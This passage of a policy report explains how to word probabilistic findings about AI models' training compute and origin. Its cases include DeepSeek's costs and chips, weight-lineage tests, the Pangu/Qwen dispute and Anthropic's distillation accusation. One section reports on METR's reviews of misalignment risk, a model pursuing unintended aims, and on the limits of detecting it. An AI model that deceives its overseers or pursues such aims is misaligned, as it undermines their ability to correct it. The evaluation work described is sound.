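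Epoch AI has defined the labels as 90 percent intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The shorter explanation in its *Data on AI Models* describes records as "accurate within" a factor of 3, 10 or 30 but omits the 90 percent. Someone who read only the shorter explanation might not expect about one estimate in ten to fall outside its range.

Epoch also records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure, while the EU and California count it toward their legal thresholds. An office that compares Epoch's figure with a legal threshold should check whether it needs to add the fine-tuning compute.

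### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million. This figure was 2.788 million chip-hours, including post-training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated in the next sentence that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators took the $5.6 million for the whole cost of developing a leading model and compared it with the total budgets of American companies. On 27 January, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's models, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

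The figure covered only the rental price of the compute for the final run. It did not include salaries, the purchase of the chips or earlier experiments. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a large development program. If it was a fifth for V3, the compute for the whole program would have cost about $28 million at the same rental price. That is only a rough guide, because their estimate concerns a later and larger model.

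V3's reported cost was misleading because it left out the experiments. Leaving them out would not have affected a finding about whether V3 met the EU's compute threshold, because the Commission does not count exploratory research. V3's training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was about a third of the threshold in any case.

DeepSeek stated the limits of its $5.6 million figure in a separate sentence, which people could drop when they quoted the number. The number would have been harder to quote without its limits if DeepSeek had put both in one sentence: "Renting the chips for the final training run alone, without earlier experiments, staff or equipment, would have cost about $5.6 million."

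### The Blackwell claim

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The United States bans their export to China. Nvidia called such reports "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

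On 23 February 2026, a senior US official made a similar claim. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were "likely" at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters called the statement a confirmation, but the statement included no evidence readers could check and no probability for the claim that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells.

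DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. This does not contradict the official, since a developer can use different chips for pre-training and post-training. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were worried about Chinese companies acquiring Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. That would not be smuggling and might not have been illegal.

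The first public technical evidence came in November from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. The chip splits this job among parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on the type of chip, so the same numbers end up in different places on a Blackwell than on a Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation. Training changes most of these numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of settings to see which would reproduce those traces.

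V4-Flash and V4-Pro both matched types of Blackwell. With so many combinations, the best match by chance should reach about 8 sigma, but the strongest evidence for each of six Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent.

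The researchers also considered whether DeepSeek had instead used specially configured AMD chips, whose export to China the United States also restricts. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that they found 377 values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. Nvidia's result matched 363 of them and AMD's matched none. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

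| Part of the official's claim | What the weights add |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips | Strong evidence, although the chips might have been rented |
| It trained the model on them | Indirect evidence, because the traces come from before training |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | Nothing |
| Their use could violate export controls | Little, because this depends on where the chips were and how DeepSeek got them |

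A developer could create a model's starting weights on one type of chip and train it on another. Suppose that all developers that train on Blackwells also create their starting weights on Blackwells, and one in ten developers that train on other chips do too. Finding that DeepSeek created its starting weights on Blackwells would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, and an analyst who began with even odds would reach a 91 percent chance that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells. The analyst could fairly call this "very likely," but the one-in-ten figure is a guess.

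Unemployment Labs acknowledges that its evidence does not prove where the training took place, yet one of its headings says the six models read as "Blackwell-trained". Tom's Hardware also presents the allegation as one about training in its headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned Blackwell chips*.

The traces don't measure compute either. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. It calculated 6ND from the published figures, then divided by the speed of the chips and an assumed training time. An analyst who multiplied that estimated number of chips by the same speed and training time would only get 6ND back, and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

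The official may have had better evidence in February and good reasons to keep it secret, but a government can protect its sources and still state each claim separately. If the evidence supported it, the official could have said: "DeepSeek very likely (80 to 95 percent) trained its next model on Blackwell chips. The chips are likely (55 to 80 percent) in Inner Mongolia. We do not know how DeepSeek obtained them, so we cannot say whether anyone broke the law. We cannot publish our evidence, and nobody outside the government has checked it."

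## Wording a finding about a model's origin

"Copied" can be as ambiguous in an accusation about AI as "from North Korea" was in the Libyan case. An official who says that Company B copied Company A's model might mean that B built its model from A's weights or that B trained its model on A's outputs. The official probably also means that B's managers knew, which doesn't follow from either of those claims.

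| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B's model derives from A's weights | A comparison of the two models | Who did it, and whether A's licence allowed it |
| B trained its model on A's outputs | Records of B's requests to A's model, or B's training data | How much the outputs improved B's model |
| B's managers did either of these knowingly | Messages, training records or witnesses | Whether they broke a rule |

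NVIDIA's Nemotron models show that one of the first two claims can be true and the other false without any wrongdoing. NVIDIA built some of them from the weights of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and says so in its documentation. It built others from its own weights or from those of Meta's Llama, and it has also used Qwen models to generate training data. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a publisher's home country does not establish a model's technical origin. If a minister asks whether Nemotron is an American model, the answer is that the publisher is American, but the origin of the weights depends on the particular model.

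### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate sets of random numbers. The main test relies on the arbitrary order of the units within a layer. If two companies trained their models separately, the 500th unit in one should not especially resemble the 500th unit in the other. If one company continued training the other's model, the two units usually still resemble each other.

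The researchers match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units are in the same positions. This gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the developers had trained the two models independently.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10^-307, too small for the computer's usual number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than the original Llama 2. For four models unrelated to Llama 2, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88, which is not statistically significant.

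A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which does not change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that shuffling does not affect. It gave values close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers replaced one of a model's layers with a version retrained from scratch. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. However, the test has no mathematical guarantee, and 141 pairs are too few to show that false matches are as rare as one in a thousand.

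The second test can also compare individual parts of two models. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. An analyst who finds a partial match should name the parts that match, because "derived from" suggests that the whole model was reused.

### Comparing memories of the training data

Outsiders can't compare weights that a company keeps private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that only requires sending text to the suspect model. It relies on models remembering recent training text slightly better than earlier text. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing show beneath the new.

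The original developer takes a sample of its own training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether texts used later in training tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data randomly and the suspect model is independent, there should be no relationship between a text's position in the training order and its probability. The test would also count a model as independent if someone else trained it on exactly the same texts in a different order.

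Even for a true derivative, the correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With enough text, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of about 10^-8 or lower for all but six of 41 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. In the three weakest cases, further training had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company could probably hide a copy this way but would ruin the model.

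The test also indicated that one Pythia model had trained on the version of the dataset with duplicates (p = 10^-60), although its documentation listed the version without them. An analyst who used the documentation to decide which models were related could therefore have been wrong before running any test.

The test's main drawback is that it requires the original developer's training data in the order it was used, which most companies keep secret. A company could run the test on a rival's model and announce a p-value that nobody else could check. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose the order of only some texts, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can repeat the test on those.

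### Cisco's verdicts

In April 2026, the American networking company Cisco released a free tool for comparing models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The tool combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1 and attaches a verdict, according to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*.

| Score | Verdict |
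|---|---|
| 1.0, or a match between the models' designs | Confirmed Match |
| Above 0.75 | High-Confidence Match |
| Above 0.65 and up to 0.75 | Weak Match |
| 0.65 or below | Not Matched |

The kit's top verdict, "Confirmed Match", can be its least reliable. The kit reports it without using the weights if the files describing two models' designs match closely enough. Yet under Cisco's own published standard for deciding whether models are related, a shared design is not enough. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, starting from different random numbers. Under the kit's rule, these would apparently be a "Confirmed Match", although neither contains any of the other's weights.

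"High-Confidence Match" is also easy to misread, because it refers to a range of similarity scores, not the quality of the evidence. Chang and colleagues, two of whom work at Cisco, use the kit's weight scores but do not treat them as "calibrated probabilities or proof of derivation".

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, counting any score above 0.70 as a match, and the kit got four of the 111 wrong. Cisco's description suggests that all four were related pairs that the kit missed, such as a 12-layer model distilled into one with 4 layers. If so, the kit found 93 percent of the related pairs and made no false matches. But a tool that wrongly matches 5 percent of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 56 right. The real error rate may also be higher because Cisco adjusted the scoring on a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one.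 The benchmark's cut-off also differs from the kit's verdicts, so a pair that scores 0.68 is labelled a "Weak Match" but counted as unrelated in the benchmark.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so their tool uses more cautious labels. The tool reports a parent only if it calculates a probability of at least 90 percent, and it labels anything from 50 to 90 percent "suggestive, not conclusive", much like the middle grades on the nuclear laboratories' scale. If two closely related parents fit about equally well, it reports a tie. In a test on 15 real models, it identified all 13 true parents. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but that result is still compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 3 percent.

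Bin Adil and Aamir word a positive result as "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X". On its own, this wording has the same weakness as "consistent with" in a nuclear report, but they partly fix this by printing the scores of unrelated models next to the result.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as related. Zhu and colleagues call a model trained on another model's outputs independent of it, while Cisco's standard counts formal distillation as a link. If two developers start from the same random numbers but train separately, Cisco's standard treats their models as independent, but Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, count them as related. A report that calls two models "related" or "independent" should therefore define the word or describe what the developer is thought to have done.

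### Why a p-value is not the chance of copying

A p-value of 0.001 means that independently trained models would produce a result at least this strong about once in a thousand comparisons. It does not mean that there is a 99.9 percent chance that one model derives from the other. To estimate the probability of copying, an analyst also needs to know how common copying is among the models being checked.

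Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models for derivatives of one company's model, and 20 of them are derivatives. The test wrongly flags one in a thousand independent models (a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent) and catches nine in ten derivatives (a power of 90 percent). It would flag about 18 of the 20 derivatives and about 10 of the 9,980 independent models. About 64 percent of the flagged models (18 of 28) would therefore be derivatives.

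| False-positive rate | Derivatives flagged | Independent models flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18 | 499 | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 18 | 100 | 15 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 18 | 10 | 64 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 18 | 1 | 95 percent |

The first row uses the false-positive rate that Cisco's benchmark could not rule out. A tool with that rate might still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a minister should not treat the models it flags as offenders.

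The same flag supports a much more confident finding of copying when investigators already had good reason to suspect the model. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a power of 90 percent, the likelihood ratio is 900. If the chance of copying was 50 percent before the test, a flag raises it to 99.9 percent. An analyst should therefore state whether the model was a suspect from the start or turned up in a search.

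Searching for a model's parent among many candidates increases the chance of a false match. Cisco's database contains about 150 base models. If each comparison had a 0.1 percent chance of a false match and the errors were independent, an entirely original model would have about a 14 percent chance of matching at least one of them.

The p-values from the best tests practically rule out coincidence. At a false-positive rate of 10^-8, the regulator would expect 0.0001 false flags among its 10,000 models. Analysts' mistakes then matter far more than chance, such as downloading the wrong file, relying on incorrect documentation or overlooking a common ancestor. If analysts made such a mistake in one comparison in a thousand, the real false-positive rate would be about 0.1 percent, and the regulator's flags would again be right 64 percent of the time. A report should therefore not claim certainty,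 even when the p-value is 10^-300.

For a strong match, an office could write: "The two models almost certainly share some of their weights. Independently trained models would match this closely less than once in 100 million comparisons. We checked the files twice and repeated the test with a second method. The match does not show which model came first or who trained them."

### What a model's outputs can show

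A company that distils a rival's model does not copy any weights, so tests on weights cannot detect the distillation. Analysts can compare the models' answers instead, but similar answers are much weaker evidence of a model's origin than matching weights.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much several models' predictions differed from those of Llama 2. CodeLlama's predictions differed slightly more than Amber's, even though Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2 and another developer trained Amber independently. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models with different origins gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

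A model's description of itself is weak evidence of its origin. A model might call itself ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or on web text that includes conversations many people have posted with ChatGPT. Suppose 40 percent of models distilled from ChatGPT call themselves ChatGPT at least occasionally, and so do 20 percent of models trained only on web text. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of distillation from 10 percent to only 18 percent.

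Even with better measurements, it is hard to work out why two models behave alike. Chang and colleagues looked for the models that most resembled the Nemotron models NVIDIA had built from its own weights. When they compared weights, Qwen models made up 11.9 percent of the closest matches, almost exactly their share of the collection. When they compared behaviour, using a larger collection, Qwen models made up 20.4 percent of the closest matches and 14.9 percent of the collection. Training data generated by Qwen could explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the two collections and methods.

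Tracing text to a model also has a mathematical limit. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) proves that an observer cannot always tell which of two models produced a set of texts, even if the set grows forever. In its example, both models write only rows of the letter x, and either can write a row of any length. The first model writes a row with an even number of letters half the time, and the second does so one time in six. If someone picks one row of each length to show the observer, the rows are the same whichever model wrote them.

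The proof depends on that choice. If the observer instead saw 20 rows drawn at random, and 10 had an even number of letters, the evidence would be about 360 times more probable under the first model. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference. Their result does not show that tracing text is always impossible, although their summary comes close to claiming this. The result is a good reason to distrust examples that an accuser has picked, such as a few screenshots of similar answers. An accuser can make a much better case by fixing the questions in advance, asking them many times and publishing all the answers.

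The training-order method can sometimes trace text too. In one version, the developer repeats the last part of its model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was about 0.001, but in a quarter of trials it was above 0.06, which is weak evidence. Another version takes less compute because it involves no retraining, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens.

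Even a perfect result would only identify the model that wrote a text. To show distillation, an investigator would have to find that text in the other company's training data, or records of the company collecting it. An office that has only compared answers could write: "The two models give unusually similar answers. Distillation could explain this, but so could similar training data. We have not seen the developer's data, and we cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is more likely."

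### Did Huawei build Pangu from Qwen?

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on 13 trillion tokens. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had instead "upcycled" Qwen, which means starting a mixture-of-experts model from the weights of an ordinary one and training it further.

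For each of four types of attention weights, the researchers calculated how widely the weights vary within each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then compared the curves of different models. Pangu's and Qwen's had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and its curves still resembled the original's.

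Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code from other models and said it had followed the licences. Code and weights are separate, so this admission neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about Qwen's weights.

The range of 0.3 to 0.7 makes 0.927 look more exceptional than it was. Within the Qwen family, some correlations were as high as 0.9, and companies often train models of different sizes separately. The comparison also covered only twelve models, or 66 pairs, far too few to show how rarely independent models reach 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued for days about the bare figure until someone showed it next to the results for unrelated models. The group's analysis was later taken offline, and no neutral party could rerun it during the dispute.

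The method did better in later tests. Zhang and Goldstein report its results on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known relationships. With the cut-off set so that the method wrongly matched 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it found 99.2 percent of the related ones. Passing that cut-off therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 99. If an analyst knew only that Pangu had passed, a 1 percent chance that Huawei had used Qwen would rise to 50 percent, and a 10 percent chance would rise to 92 percent. A score far above the cut-off would be stronger evidence, and one barely above it would be weaker. The benchmark supports the method in general, but it is not a second test of Pangu.

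Yoon and colleagues expressed their confidence inconsistently. Their summary refers to evidence that Pangu "is derived from" Qwen, while their introduction says it "may have been derived". They also wrote of plagiarism, copyright violation and fabricated information, which no correlation can establish. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others build on the model if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did use it, the main questions would be whether Huawei kept the notices and described its own work truthfully.

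The group could have written: "The attention weights of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B vary from layer to layer in an unusually similar way. Their average correlation is 0.93, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs we checked and up to 0.9 within the Qwen family. This supports the explanation that Huawei started from Qwen's weights, but we do not know how often independent models match this closely. Huawei's early training files could settle the question." Huawei could still have denied the claim, but it would have had a specific request for those files to answer.

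### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

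Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular laboratory "with high confidence". It based these attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It reported no analysis of the three companies' models.

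These account records are better evidence of who was responsible than the models would have been. Comparing answers might suggest that a model had learned from Claude but could not identify who collected the data. The records are much weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards.

| Part of the accusation | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|
| People at the three laboratories controlled the accounts | Account and network records, sometimes supported by other companies |
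| They collected answers to train their own models | Large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at particular skills |
| The answers went into models that the laboratories released | For MiniMax, the timing of the requests and of its product launch; nothing comparable for the other two |
| The progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models | None beyond the campaigns themselves |

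"High confidence" applied only to the first row, but a reader could easily take it to cover the whole announcement. The last row matters most for policy, because Anthropic used it to argue that China's progress does not show that export controls are failing. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accused. That is a good reason to want outside confirmation, though it does not make the accusation false.

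Anthropic also attributed very different shares of the 16 million exchanges to the three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is listed first but accounts for only about 1 percent. If each of its exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A small amount of well-chosen data can still matter a great deal in post-training, so the volume alone does not determine how much DeepSeek gained.

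Some of the counts may be too high. Anthropic said the laboratories reached Claude through resellers, which mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic would have had to separate the laboratories' traffic from the rest, and it did not publish a margin of error. The records also don't show who approved the work. Tracing accounts to a company's researchers is strong evidence that its staff were involved, but a claim about the company's leaders would need more evidence.

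The announcement does not include the underlying records or a response from any of the three companies. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the records, since publishing them could expose customers' data and help the laboratories avoid detection. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, any of which might be able to check the attribution. A government that did so could add support by stating what it had examined, but not by merely repeating the accusation.

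On the same day, the unnamed US official made the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. That claim was about hardware, while Anthropic's was about data, and neither is evidence for the other. A reader of both stories could easily have combined them into a single accusation that DeepSeek had stolen its next model.

If its evidence supported each part, Anthropic could have written: "Account and network records give us high confidence that staff of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax controlled these accounts. They very likely (80 to 95 percent) collected Claude's answers to train their own models. We have not tested those models and do not know how much the answers improved them. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges and MiniMax for about 80 percent."

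## Putting the finding into a report for policymakers

A fixed form makes it harder to apply a confidence grade given for one claim, such as Anthropic's "high confidence", to a whole announcement, because each claim has its own place and readers can see when one is missing. The following form has nine parts, most of which come from nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies. The rest are proposals.

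| Part | Mistake it should prevent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question | One answer to two questions, like Livermore's overall "inconclusive" | Nuclear forensics, where the investigating authority sets the questions |
| 2. What the office measured | Taking an assumption for a measurement | The IAEA's forensics guide |
| 3. The finding, with a probability in words and numbers | Reading "may" as proof or as ignorance | The words come from intelligence agencies; a number beside every word is a proposal |
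| 4. Confidence and the reasons for it, in a separate sentence | Using "low confidence" to mean "probably false" | The American rule on separate sentences and the British practice of giving reasons |
| 5. Alternatives still open | Reading "consistent with" as "came from" | The IAEA's forensics guide |
| 6. The detection limit | Reading "not detected" as "did not happen" | Test-ban monitoring; a fixed place for the limit is a proposal |
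| 7. What the office did not assess | Stretching the finding, as readers did with the 2007 estimate on Iran | A footnote in that estimate; moving it into the main text is a proposal |
| 8. What evidence would change the judgment | Filing the report when a phone call could settle the matter | British intelligence practice, in part |
| 9. Who decides what follows | Treating a finding as a verdict | The test-ban treaty; repeating the rule in every report is a proposal |

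The third part of the form prints the number, despite the British preference for words over exact percentages, because experiments with readers support doing so. But nobody has tested all nine parts together, and a busy minister might not read them all. An office that has to shorten the form should keep the finding, the reasons for its confidence and the name of whoever decides next.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its support

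AI evaluators already publish reports with some of these parts. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree.

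"METR agrees with Anthropic" and "METR finds Anthropic's case inadequate" are therefore both true, and a single grade would have hidden one of them.

METR's October review concerned misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

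The reason for the finding is more useful here than its grade. A finding that depends on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds once the company trains a more capable model, whereas one that depended on good safeguards might still hold. The doubt about methods amounts to a detection limit, like the CTBTO's for small explosions.

Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Any office that depends on a developer for access should give the same information in the second part of the form.

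In a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR answered two questions separately. It judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Separating the questions was helpful, but "plausible" was too vague because it could mean 10 percent or 60 percent.

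### A preliminary and a final report on one model

Suppose a country requires developers to notify a regulator of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including the compute used to train any earlier model whose weights the developer built on. A company releases Heron, a model with 50 billion parameters, and declares that it trained Heron from scratch with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A technical office compares Heron with 150 older models, and its software flags a resemblance to Kestrel, which another company released a year earlier. Kestrel's developer reported training it with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

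The office assumes that 5 percent of models described as trained from scratch have an undisclosed parent. Its search flags 90 percent of derived models and 10 percent of independent ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. A flag therefore raises the odds that such a model has an undisclosed parent from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is a probability of about 32 percent.

The compute finding depends on the finding about origin. If Heron's developer trained it from scratch, token counts from similar models suggest about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and a 28 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. If Heron derives from Kestrel, Kestrel's training alone accounts for nine tenths of the threshold, and the office puts the chance at 65 percent. Weighting these by the chance of each origin, 68 percent for training from scratch and 32 percent for derivation from Kestrel, gives an overall chance of about 40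 percent.

After the preliminary report, the regulator requests the training records. The developer hands over its logs and explains that a contractor supplied the starting weights. The first file in the logs is identical to Kestrel's released weights. The logs show further training on 10 trillion tokens, which took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The main remaining uncertainty is Kestrel's reported compute. The office gives it a standard uncertainty of 15 percent, or 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimated total is then about 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold, which means a 93 percent chance that the true total exceeds it. A 1 percent chance that the finding about Heron's origin is wrong lowers this to about 92 percent.

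| Part | Preliminary report, after one week | Final report, after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Do Heron's weights derive from another model's? Does its training compute exceed 10^25 FLOP under the notification rule? | The same two questions. |
| 2. Measured | We counted Heron's parameters and compared its weights with those of 150 models. We inferred the number of training tokens from similar models. | We confirmed the match with a second method and examined the developer's logs. We took Kestrel's compute from its developer's published figure. |
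| 3. Finding on origin | Heron's weights are unlikely (about 32 percent) to derive from Kestrel's. | Heron's weights almost certainly (about 99 percent) derive from Kestrel's. |
| 3. Finding on compute | The total is unlikely (about 40 percent) to exceed 10^25 FLOP. | The total very likely (about 92 percent) exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Our central estimate is 1.2 × 10^25. |
| 4. Confidence | We have low confidence in both findings. One automated search produced the match, and we do not know how many tokens the developer used. | We have high confidence in the finding on origin because two methods and the logs agree. We have moderate confidence in the finding on compute because nobody has checked Kestrel's figure. |
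| 5. Alternatives | The match could be a coincidence, or both models could derive from a third. | If Kestrel's true compute was below 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, Heron's total is below the threshold. |
| 6. Detection limit | Our search misses about one derived model in ten. Weights do not show how much compute went into them. | We cannot detect training that the developer left out of its logs. |
| 7. Not assessed | Distillation, Kestrel's licence, and what the developer's staff knew. | The same three matters. |
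| 8. What would change this | The developer's training logs could settle both questions within weeks. | Kestrel's training records could move the compute finding either way. |
| 9. Who decides | The regulator decides whether to request the logs. | The regulator decides whether the developer had to notify it. A court would decide whether anyone broke Kestrel's licence. |

"Unlikely" is the correct American term for 40 percent, but a minister who saw only the word might have dropped the matter, which is harder to do when the report also gives the percentage.

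Even the final compute finding is inconclusive under the nuclear laboratories' rule for legal limits. The rule requires the total to exceed the threshold by three standard deviations, or about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the excess is only 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The office can report a 92 percent chance that the total is above the threshold without calling the finding proof.

The final report should begin with what has changed and why: "We now think Heron almost certainly derives from Kestrel, because the developer's logs begin with Kestrel's released weights." In May, METR updated its review after Anthropic planned changes to its report. METR kept the original review available and described the differences in an appendix, so readers could check what had changed.

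The developer's declared figure of 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP remains unexplained, as it matches neither the further training in its logs nor the total. The IAEA looks for contradictions of this kind when it evaluates a state's nuclear programme. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares the state's reports with what inspectors have collected and with information from other sources, such as the press or other governments. It does this for each state roughly once a year.

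Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the agency uses. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements scores highest for feasibility because nobody has to consent to it. Voluntary reporting by developers comes next. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data center score low because no central body can demand them. An office that adopted the method today would therefore have many articles to compare but few inspection results. It would also have to avoid counting a developer's compute figure again each time a news story repeats it.

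### Phrases to avoid

Most of the replacements below use the preliminary figures for Heron.

| Phrase | How readers misread it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron may exceed the threshold" | As proof, or as "nobody knows" | "Heron is unlikely (about 40 percent) to exceed the threshold" |
| "It is plausible that Heron derives from Kestrel" | As anything from a slim chance to a probable one | "There is about a 32 percent chance that Heron derives from Kestrel" |
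| "Consistent with derivation from Kestrel" | "Derived from Kestrel" | "A match like this is about nine times as probable if Heron derives from Kestrel as if it does not" |
| "Low confidence", with no reason | "Probably false" | "We have low confidence because we do not know how many tokens the developer used" |
| "Up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP" | As the best estimate | "About 7 × 10^24 FLOP if trained from scratch, with a 90 percent range of 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25" |
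| "No evidence of undeclared training" | "There was no undeclared training" | "We found none, but we could not have detected a run missing from the logs" |
| "The developer copied Kestrel" | As deliberate theft | "Heron's weights derive from Kestrel's. We did not assess who knew this" |

"Nine times as probable" is a likelihood ratio, so it should always appear next to the 32 percent.

### Is the science good enough for numbers?

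The 32 percent in the preliminary report is less exact than it looks, because it assumes that 5 percent of supposedly original models have an undisclosed parent. The result would be 16 percent if the true share were 2 percent, and 50 percent if it were 10 percent.

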